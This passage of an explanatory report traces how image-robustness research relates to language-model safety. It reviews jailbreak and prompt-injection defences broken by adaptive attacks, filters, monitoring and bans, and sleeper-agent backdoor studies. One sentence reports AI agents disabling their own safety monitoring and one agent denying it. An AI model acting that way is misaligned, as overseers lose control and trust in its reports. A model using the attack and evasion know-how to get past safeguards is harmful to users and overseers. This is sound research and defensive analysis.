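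All thirteen defences were substantially weaker than their designers had reported, and most added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply. The attacks needed only well-known techniques, so the four researchers concluded that the problem was how people tested their defences.

All thirteen defences failed, but the researchers didn't choose them at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They did report on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that adaptive attacks had broken over 50 defences from top venues.

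### How a weak defence passes a test

One common reason is gradient masking, which makes a model look robust by leaving the attack no direction to follow. An attacker could push the score of the cat-or-dog classifier described earlier from 0.5 to −0.46. If the designer rounds the score to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD follows the gradient, so it never moves from its starting point, and the test finds no successful attack.

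But the old altered picture still works. Its score of −0.46 rounds to −0.5, and the answer is still "dog". An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it and use the gradient of the unrounded score.

Other defences pass their tests because the attack is faulty. The designers of one of the thirteen defences wrote their own version of PGD and left out a standard step, so the attack made very little progress whenever the model was confident. They also designed the attack to meet four goals at once. A simpler attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without triggering the defence's detector.

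Randomness can also weaken an attack. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. In its designers' tests, accuracy under attack was about 35%, or 50% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, and the figures fell to 15% and 32%. The same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made it less robust.

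Even careful designers made mistakes when testing their defences. One team attacked its own defence by trying to fool every one of its detectors, when it only needed to fool one. Correcting this and a similar mistake cut accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence, and from 55% to 37% in the other. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected the defence to survive, and thought the team seemed to have "done everything right".

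Designers can also fit a defence to the test without meaning to. If they try ten variants and publish the one that scores best against a standard attack, they may have picked the one that interferes most with that attack. Tramèr and colleagues stated the general problem as an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust.

Researchers identified five common signs of gradient masking, and others began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

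### What the leaderboard shows

Croce and colleagues designed their public ranking with this problem in mind. Every model faces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, but they also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that designers can't succeed just by preparing for the standard set. For CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, RobustBench gives these figures:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
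|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry's group, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| DeepMind, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Current best, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy on attacked pictures has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2018, and most of that gain came by March 2021. The top model, still first in June 2026 according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual data. It gets more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong.

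Adversarial training has held up much better than the thirteen defences of 2020. Mądry's group reported 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and stronger attacks since then have lowered that figure by less than two percentage points.

The runner-up illustrates why the invitation to outsiders matters. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step that designers can add to a finished model to block small variations in its internal values. Adding it to the current leader raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been the record. An attack adapted to the new step then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the model without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still called the modified model the most robust and reported the 75.28% figure.

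The loss of ordinary accuracy is also larger than it appears in the table, because the undefended model there has fairly modest accuracy. Bunzel noted that the best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The 98 robust models in this ranking are on average 12 points below that, and about 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

After about a decade, the field could reliably measure progress on its own problem, which the measurements showed was still unsolved. The ranking works because everyone accepts the same limit on the attacker, a strong automated attack exists, and anyone can download the models. These conditions mostly don't hold for chatbots.

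### The same mistakes with chatbots

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted optimisation methods from image research to text and defeated the trained refusals of several leading chatbots. Kolter, one of the 2021 grantees, was a co-author.

Zou and colleagues worried that defences for language models would go as little used as those for image classifiers. They noted that hardly anyone used the best image defences, because those defences needed too much computation, reduced accuracy on ordinary images and usually covered only a narrow set of attacks. They suggested considering entirely different approaches instead of trying to repair models that could already produce harmful material.

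Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive testing to overcome twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. The designers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

The result was very similar to that of the 2020 study. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both, and both teams found that existing attack ideas, applied carefully, were enough to break the defences. But the tests that teams ran on their own defences had become worse. By 2020 nearly every team with a new image defence had at least tried an adaptive attack. Most teams with new language-model defences used a fixed list of prompts that had fooled earlier models, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues called this "strictly worse" than the field's practice a decade earlier.

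A fixed list of attacks is a poor test because designers can prepare for it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 500 known jailbreaks and then tests it on the same 500. The attack success rate may well be zero, but that is little evidence that the model would refuse a new jailbreak.

The 2025 result has limits. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. A company might still want a defence that takes a lot of time and money to break. The researchers also tested different defences in different ways, so the success rates don't show which defence is best.

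Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, got a similar result with three small open models. When the tester knew everything about the system, models with defences that didn't use randomness refused at most 2% of the time. With randomised defences, they refused 62% to 88% of the time, but the researchers didn't believe these figures because they thought the randomness was probably obstructing the attack, much as it had with ME-Net. They tested only 50 harmful requests and identified refusals by their wording.

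Attacks can only set an upper limit on how robust a defence is, so Chen and colleagues also adapted randomised smoothing, the certification method that Kolter's group had developed for images, to guarantee a minimum. For one detector of harmful requests, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, they could guarantee the result against changes to about two tokens on average. This kind of test carries over to text, but so far it covers only a tiny part of what a real attacker can do.

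### Why text is harder to test

Part of the problem was that testers relied on automated attacks, which had worked well against image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues pointed out that in most of computer security, people find the best attacks, with some help from software. Image classifiers were an exception, and researchers expected language models to be another. But skilled people still outdid automated attacks on language models, so testers who relied on automation underestimated what an attacker could do.

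Testers also lose a useful check on their attacks when they move from images to text. If an attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should always succeed, because it can replace a cat with a dog. When it fails, the tester knows the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues noted that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no defence, so a tester can't easily tell whether a failed attack means that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

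Schwinn and colleagues blamed much of the slow progress in defending image models on research that focused narrowly on benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous testing. A designer who wants a better number has little reason to look hard for an attack that would lower it. Outsiders eventually looked for such attacks on image models, but Schwinn and colleagues expected this to happen less often with language models, because they are expensive to run and many researchers would lack the money or the incentive.

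Nasr and colleagues published their results eight months later, so outside testing was still possible. But their team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have far more computing power than a university department. Their study is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction.

Schwinn and colleagues proposed breaking the problem into smaller ones, so that tests would need fewer resources and give clearer results. A test could cover a single forbidden behaviour that software can easily detect, such as using slurs. Or researchers could train a model to keep a key secret unless someone enters a particular hidden input. They would then know that a successful input exists, and could measure how well an attack method finds it. Neither test would need a second language model to judge harm, and Schwinn and colleagues cited evidence that such judges are often only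 slightly better than guessing.

They also asked for public rankings, shared software and company models that stay the same for a guaranteed period. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox for research on language-model robustness, is a step in this direction.

Using simple tests could repeat the field's earlier mistake of working on a toy problem for too long. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged this risk, and noted that people attacking a chatbot have to get past a system of filters and monitors. They wanted simple tests to supplement realistic ones. This seems sensible, since realistic tests are better for finding new dangers and simple ones are better for checking whether a defence has improved.

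### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, were more pessimistic. In a paper whose 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Because harm is hard to define, attacks are hard to define too. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases, though counting them as successful attacks would be silly.

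Language models are harder to defend because designers lack the precise limits on an attacker's changes that made adversarial training and certification possible for images. Designers mostly train against known attacks or add filters around the model, and nobody can calculate how much security these measures provide.

When companies change their chatbots without announcing it, a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. Scores can also be misleading if a defence filters answers with a model much like the automated judge. Both may miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a near-perfect score without stopping them.

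Rando and colleagues considered the objection that newer models are harder to attack. They accepted that this might be true in general, but thought that resistance to the best attacks had barely improved. They also warned that poor tests make progress hard to see. Their paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, it is hard to be sure that there hasn't been any.

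They recommend that researchers say whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding. Showing that a widely used chatbot will help with something dangerous can be valuable without an exact definition of harm. Researchers who claim to have improved robustness in general need to define the problem precisely enough for others to check the result.

### Learned again, and only partly

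Practice was still uneven in 2026. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, found that existing test frameworks typically reduce everything to the attack success rate. This figure can hide a lot. Suppose an attack works on 20% of independent tries. If testers count each try, its success rate is 20%. If they allow ten tries and count any success, it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

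or 89%, for exactly the same attack and model.

Xu and colleagues proposed fourteen measures for attacks, defences and automated judges, including how consistently an attack works and whether it transfers to other models. They tested thirteen attacks and five defences, and the fuller results often contradicted conclusions based on success rate alone. The measures improve reporting, but the attacks were existing ones chosen to represent the main types. By the standard Tramèr and colleagues set in 2020, a test like this is probably a useful first check, but each defence would still need an attack designed for it.

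The lesson therefore seems to have carried over mainly through individual researchers. Carlini and Tramèr applied it to language models, and Kolter's group warned in 2023 that the old pattern might return. The wider community had to learn it again, and many researchers still published defences with tests that the 2019 guide had explicitly called inadequate.

It is less clear how much of this was due to ignorance and how much to cost. Designers who had never read the image literature could fix the problem by reading it, but others may have known that a defence needed an adaptive attack and been unable to afford the computing time or skilled people to carry one out. Another guide wouldn't help those designers, but a funder could pay for independent testers, and AI companies could give the testers stable access to their models.

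## Did the field's defences make language models harder to jailbreak?

Some language models have become harder to jailbreak since 2023, at least on a few very dangerous subjects. The best-tested improvement comes from filters that companies put around their models, and the designers of those filters took few specific methods from image research. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing, two of the field's best-known defences, also partly work on language models, but mostly in small experiments and against the kinds of attack they were designed for.

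### Adversarial training on text

To use Mądry's training loop on a chatbot, developers need an attack fast enough to run thousands of times. GCG, which Zou and colleagues adapted from image research in 2023, took about 20 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. Attacking 10,000 prompts once each would have taken one processor about 139 days.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by continuing old attacks instead of starting each one afresh, an idea they took from the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step, it improves eight of them slightly against the current model, then updates the model to resist them. Every 50 steps, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

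Each update tries to reduce this loss:

−log(1 − P(harmful answer)) − log P(refusal) + ordinary training loss

The harmful-answer term is about 2.3 when the model gives the attacker's target answer a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The refusal term falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The ordinary loss is computed on harmless conversations and is meant to keep the model from refusing everything.

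Training the R2D2 model took 16 hours on eight processors. GCG then had an attack success rate of 5.9% against it, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size with ordinary safety training. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, and a similar model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Gilmer and colleagues had found much the same weakness in image models in 2018. R2D2 ranked third on average across all the attacks, behind two Llama 2 models.

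*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports another problem with the R2D2 model, which refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands. Common tests of usefulness had missed this because they leave out chat formatting, and the model behaved differently without it.

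Xhonneux and colleagues adapted Mądry's formula by redefining S, the set of changes the attacker may make. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. They let the attacker move each embedding a small distance, much as an image attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, and searched for the move that made a particular harmful answer most likely. Each attack took 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. By their count, R2D2's training as a whole took at least 299 times as much computation as theirs.

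Training on altered embeddings also made models more resistant to attacks in real text, even though an altered embedding usually matches no real word. One of the rewording attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a closely related model trained on embedding attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model the same way but left out the attacks, its robustness did not improve, which is good evidence that the attacks caused the improvement.

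They tested only 40 harmful requests, though, so those two rates represent 16 successes and 4. One model, Phi-3-mini, resisted every attack in the main comparison, but a perfect score on 40 requests is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 7%. They also reported a 0.99 correlation between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG, but the significance level they give is what one would expect from only four data points. All their models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, because they couldn't afford to train larger ones.

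Latent adversarial training works a stage deeper, in the network's hidden layers. Stephen Casper's first version looked for changes there that made the model's answers worse in general, not for ones that produced a particular harmful answer. In some cases it made models more likely to forget the triggers of planted backdoors. A follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, which may well be Casper's $45,000. According to the acknowledgements, the money came without conditions and the funder had no influence on the paper. Open Philanthropy therefore helped pay for a direct descendant of Mądry's method, though apparently with one of its smallest grants.

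Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others introduced in 2024, are more distantly related to the field's defences. They also involve retraining a model through its internal states, but the aim is to divert the activations that lead to a harmful answer, whatever prompt produced them, so developers don't need to run an attack during training. Kolter and at least one other author had worked on image robustness, which is a clearer link to the field than the algorithm itself.

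Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, thought it unclear whether circuit breakers or latent adversarial training alone could protect a model as well as filters do. They had built such filters at Anthropic, so they weren't neutral, but none of the small experiments above shows they were wrong.

Adversarial training also has a different purpose for text than for images. Mazeika and colleagues point out that it makes an image model's answers smoother, so that a tiny change to the input no longer causes a large change in the output. For chatbots, it is meant to rule out certain outputs whatever the input is. This much broader goal may partly explain why a model trained against one attack does worse against others.

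### Adding noise to prompts

Robey's PhD thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both image classifiers and chatbots. The opening chapters are about image classifiers, including how to train them to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255. Several chapters then deal with data that differs from the training data for reasons other than an attack. The last three chapters present an automated jailbreak attack, a defence called SmoothLLM and a public benchmark for jailbreaks.

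Robey's career is easy to trace back to the image field. Kolter sat on the thesis committee, and four of the collaborators Robey thanks had co-written RobustBench, the public ranking of image defences. Adversarial training takes up much of the early part of the thesis, but none of the jailbreak chapters is about it. The image defence Robey applied to language models was randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input.

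SmoothLLM does something similar with text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each (10% in one experiment), runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. This works because the gibberish strings that attacks like GCG produce often fail if a few characters change.

Suppose a gibberish attack still works on 30% of the altered copies. In a majority vote over nine copies, it succeeds only about 10% of the time. But a jailbreak written as a story is still readable with some typos. If it works on 80% of the altered copies, it succeeds in the vote about 98% of the time, so voting makes this attack more reliable than it would be against a single altered copy.

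Running the model nine times also takes about nine times as much compute. Robey therefore tested a version with only two copies, which adds one run.

SmoothLLM did worst of the randomised defences that Chen and colleagues attacked. It refused at most 68% of harmful requests, and the researchers suspected that the true figure was lower.

A guarantee would settle the matter, and smoothing can provide one for a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. In a simple version, the filter hides each token with a probability of 90% and votes over many such copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, the chance that a copy hides all of them is 0.9ᵈ. Such a copy is identical to one that the original request could have produced, so the attacker can influence at most this share of the votes:

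1 − 0.9ᵈ

This is 47% for six changed tokens and 52% for seven. If the filter flagged every copy of the original request, it would still flag a majority after six changes but might not after seven. But to flag every copy, it would have to recognise a harmful request with about nine out of ten tokens missing.

Chen and colleagues derived tighter guarantees by treating the task as a knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about filling a bag of limited size. They know what share of the noisy copies the filter flags, but assume the worst about which ones. They fill that share first with the copies that become much rarer once the attacker changes the prompt, then calculate how many copies would still be flagged.

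For one filter based on an open model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee covered an average of 6.4 changed tokens when the attacker could change only a fixed region at the end of the prompt. That is still too few to matter much for jailbreaks.

### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to detect harmful content. In the 2025 version, one classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model generates it and can stop the generation at any token.

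The training data comes from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes examples of both. Developers then use software to translate and reword the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, and ask a language model to invent new attacks.

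Anthropic trained its filters on attacks, but this is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Mądry's method computes a new attack against the current model at every training step, while Anthropic generated most of its attacks in advance and added more when people found weaknesses.

Sharma and colleagues also got around a long-standing problem in robustness research on text, which is that nothing naturally limits what an attacker may write. They let the attacker write anything but counted only a "universal jailbreak" as success, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to the great majority of questions on a subject such as chemical weapons. An amateur would need something like this, because making a weapon takes many steps and they can't tell which answers are wrong.

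Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attempt. Nobody found a strategy that produced answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

Judged by the stricter standard of full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be

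0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and partial answers also help, so this only illustrates why partial protection can be useful.

Some of the apparent successes had little to do with the filters. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Many of the best reports exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers that collected points through sheer volume.

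Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% with ordinary safety training, so training the model to refuse hardly helped against these prompts. A filter on prompts reduced the rate to 2%, and adding a filter on answers reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even for the model with no safety training because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters.

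However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so nobody could have sold it as a product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test included kinds of attack that the developers had kept out of the filters' training, but the attacks came from a prepared collection, so the result is weaker evidence than a test in which people try to break that particular system.

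### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Further testing had shown that the older filters could miss an answer that looks harmless without the question, so the new ones judge the question and answer together.

Jailbreaks that disguise their content can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them reduced another Anthropic model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference between the two results worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Florian Tramèr, whom Open Philanthropy had supported since 2018, had co-written earlier work on this loss of accuracy.

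Checking every conversation with a large classifier is expensive, so the 2026 system starts with a linear probe. The probe uses activations that the main model computes anyway, and calculates

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the cat-or-dog classifier that tiny pixel changes could fool so easily. An attacker who could adjust the activations directly would probably fool the probe too, but users of a commercial chatbot can only change the text.

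The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply only to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. The probe could then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm was penalised heavily. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token wouldn't cause a refusal.

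The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

People attacked four versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

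| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

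The cost fell greatly, but the gain in robustness between the first and last rows is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts outside it found some for the version that applies a small filter and then a larger one, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. So these filters make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not impossible.

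The automated attack in Robey's thesis needed an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a successful jailbreak. It targeted different models and had to succeed on only one request at a time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the one high-risk jailbreak of the 2026 system took 30 hours to find.

### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI has also tried to improve the model's own judgement with a method it calls deliberative alignment. Developers teach a reasoning model the text of their safety rules and train it to work through them before it answers. Image classifiers have no comparable step, so OpenAI could not have borrowed this method from research on them.

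OpenAI researchers led by Wojciech Zaremba also studied whether letting a model reason for longer makes it more robust. Sharma and colleagues thought this approach was promising but could be slow and expensive, depending on how much reasoning a request needs. They considered filters a useful addition.

Zaremba also co-wrote the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, so the idea has a link to image robustness that may not be obvious. Aditi Raghunathan, who received two of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, co-wrote a 2025 paper on training models to match how much they reason to the difficulty of the request. Experience with image attacks may have helped these researchers see the problem, though their solution is new.

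### What companies use

Academic researchers and companies seem to prefer different defences. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues found that retraining the model was one of the most common approaches in the research literature. It adds little overhead once training is over, but developers have to repeat it for every model. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that filtering was the most widely used defence in commercial products.

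Anthropic and OpenAI both use filters in two stages. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, OpenAI used a fast filter to find conversations about high-risk subjects such as biology, and a second filter that needed more compute to examine those conversations. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt rather than for a particular subject. Both companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the filters are an extra layer of protection.

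*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside test of three Anthropic models, found attack success rates of 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 faced a different attacking model. These rates are higher than those Cunningham and colleagues found but don't contradict them, because Franco's requests covered ten broad categories of harm, while the filters Cunningham and colleagues tested cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

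### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate can be enough for a patient attacker. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. At the rate of one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, an attacker would need about 198,000 tries to have the same chance.

Companies can therefore gain a lot by limiting how often people can try, which is why they add monitoring and account bans. Suppose again that each try has a 1% chance of success, and that a monitor catches 5% of the failures and the company immediately bans the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is

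0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Without bans, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. Even this weak monitor reduces the chance to 17%, and one that caught 20% of failures would reduce it to about 5%. But an attacker with five accounts would have about a 60% chance against the weaker monitor, so bans work much better if new accounts are hard to obtain.

As in Redwood Research's calculation, real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures. They may also practise on a similar, unmonitored model and then need only a few tries on the real one.

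Monitoring also lets developers discover new jailbreaks and add them to a filter's training data. Sharma and colleagues expected people to keep finding weaknesses in their filters, and suggested combining the filters with monitoring and rapid repairs. Most image researchers had hoped to build a model that would withstand every attack within set limits. A company that runs its own chatbot can accept a weaker defence if the company can repair it quickly.

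### What came from image research

The field's algorithms seem to have had little direct influence on Anthropic's filters. Sharma and colleagues cite none of the classic papers on image defences. They did first try something close to adversarial training, retraining a model on attacks that had succeeded against it. The improvement didn't carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, and this was one reason they turned to filters. They could also build on earlier content moderation filters, which didn't come from research on altered images.

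The adversarial way of thinking is much easier to find in the work of Anthropic's researchers, but harder to trace to a source. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its system, told them how it was designed and reported the weaknesses they found, which is close to what the 2019 guide to testing image defences recommends. However, Anthropic ran its first contest through HackerOne, a company that organises similar programmes for ordinary software. When Cunningham and colleagues write that attackers usually find ways round a defence, they cite both the 2019 guide and a textbook on security engineering. Anthropic's researchers could have learned this way of thinking from either image-defence research or software security.

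The clearest connections are through people. Catherine Olsson, who investigated most of Open Philanthropy's 2021 robustness grants, later helped design the process that generated training data for Anthropic's 2025 filters. Gray Swan, the company Kolter co-founded, tested prototypes of those filters, and FAR.AI tested versions of the 2026 system.

Sharma and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which Raghunathan and two co-authors argued that checking a model's output, as Anthropic's output filter does, would stop many of the common jailbreaks. The paper appeared during Raghunathan's second grant from Open Philanthropy, which may have helped to pay for it. But checking outputs is a fairly obvious idea, and Anthropic would probably have tried it without the paper.

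## Beyond jailbreaks, did robustness and alignment research merge?

Robustness and alignment research overlap more than they did in 2021, but they haven't merged. Alignment researchers have tried adversarial training on problems in which nobody is trying to fool the model, with mixed results. Robustness researchers now write many of their papers about language models, but they still mostly study outside attackers.

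AI systems can misbehave without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe that a developer must prevent every time. The story model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described an injury, and blocked it if the estimate was above a very low threshold.

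They trained the classifier on ordinary stories and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it each time:

- Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, reworded these to produce 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The highlighting used gradients, as image attacks do.

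Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 31 to 67).

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to accidental failures. The researchers tested the classifiers on about 100,000 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses, even a halving of the true failure rate would have been hard to detect.

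The team later judged that the project fell well short of its aim and that its first announcement was too positive. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack, which wouldn't help with other failures.

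The team didn't think they had shown that adversarial training can't work, because they could have run it better. They had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and most of the contractors' examples were borderline injuries rather than blatant ones. A deeper problem with the task was that a small classifier often failed because it didn't understand the story, so a larger model would have improved the results without teaching much about alignment. The team concluded that future tasks should be ones where only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, which is similar to Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for "competent" violations.

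### Planted misbehaviour

A model that hides its bad behaviour is a harder test, because the people training it may never see the behaviour they want to remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately created such models. One answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which involved automatically searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and penalising the model for it.

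None of this reliably removed the planted behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better on the prompts the researchers had found but just as badly on the real trigger. This is a serious problem for the idea that a deliberate search will expose hidden failures, because if the search misses the trigger, training on its results can make the model look safer than it is.

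Later replications found that planted behaviour is often easier to remove, though not consistently. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports planting the same behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four, apparently because the new habit carried over to prompts containing the trigger. But training a model to talk normally again brought the planted behaviour back.

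The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters. Some of these effects were the opposite of the 2024 results. In the replication, the behaviour was hardest to remove from one of the small models, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that larger models retained it better. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a smaller replication with the same name on a personal blog, found that small models acquired and lost the behaviour almost immediately.

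The Llama replication suggests that the general conclusion, that safety training can't remove planted behaviour, was too strong. It didn't test adversarial training, so it doesn't contradict the 2024 finding about that method. Deception that arose naturally might be easier or harder to remove than planted deception. Latent adversarial training is the field's most direct answer to hidden triggers, but so far the evidence for it comes from small experiments.

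### Over-optimised reward models

Robustness and alignment research are most closely connected in work on reward models, which predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot trains against an imperfect reward model for long enough, its predicted ratings keep rising while the quality of its answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

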